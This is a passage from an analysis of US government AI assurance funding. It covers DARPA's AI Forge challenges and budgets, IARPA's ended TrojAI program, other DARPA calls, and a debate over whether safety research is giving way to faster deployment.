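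The second round's list has nine challenges and adds assurance as a fourth topic, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. One of the nine is about controlling AI systems that do research on their own. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months, which should help it avoid repeating TrojAI's slow response to language models.

In a June letter in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, the program manager mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. AI Forge then capped first-round projects at $1.5 million each, including overhead but not computing, which the program supplies separately. At that cap, ten projects in each of two rounds would cost up to $30 million a year, but DARPA has not announced how many it will fund.

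IARPA is among the program's sponsors, so it still has some part in assurance research. A university can submit only one short proposal per round, and the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. Each project lasts 12 months, which is a short time to hire researchers, run experiments and publish the results. The program could continue for years without giving any one team secure funding.

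Other funding calls are broader or lean toward capability. DICE (Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence), a 2026 DARPA call, seems from its name to be about making many AI systems work together, with control as a condition. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for enabling technologies in artificial intelligence* describes another call that covers "transformative AI", secure software, attack and defense in cyberspace, and conflict over information. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), from the office that runs AI Forge and DICE, is open for ideas until June 2027. Researchers could apply to it with good assurance ideas or with plans to build more capable agents.

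### Less safety research, or faster use of it?

Critics could reasonably say that the government is turning away from safety research. IARPA let TrojAI end with an important problem unsolved, dropped bias from BENGAL's topics and directed its new AI programs to other uses. ODNI's stated priority is speed, and Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* reported in March 2026 that the office was writing policies and standards to get AI into use sooner.

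Supporters could reply that years of research are worth little if no agency uses the results, and that standards, a marketplace and short projects are ways to fix this. They could also point out that AI Forge addresses the control of advanced AI more directly than any earlier DARPA program.

The evidence favors the critics on IARPA and the supporters on DARPA. IARPA has replaced little of the assurance research it finished, and a marketplace can't supply methods that nobody has invented. DARPA has kept funding assurance, but increasingly as a way to get AI into service. Its AI Forge report, for example, says the benefits of models that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make such models secure. A program less focused on deployment might have examined whether the military should use them at all.
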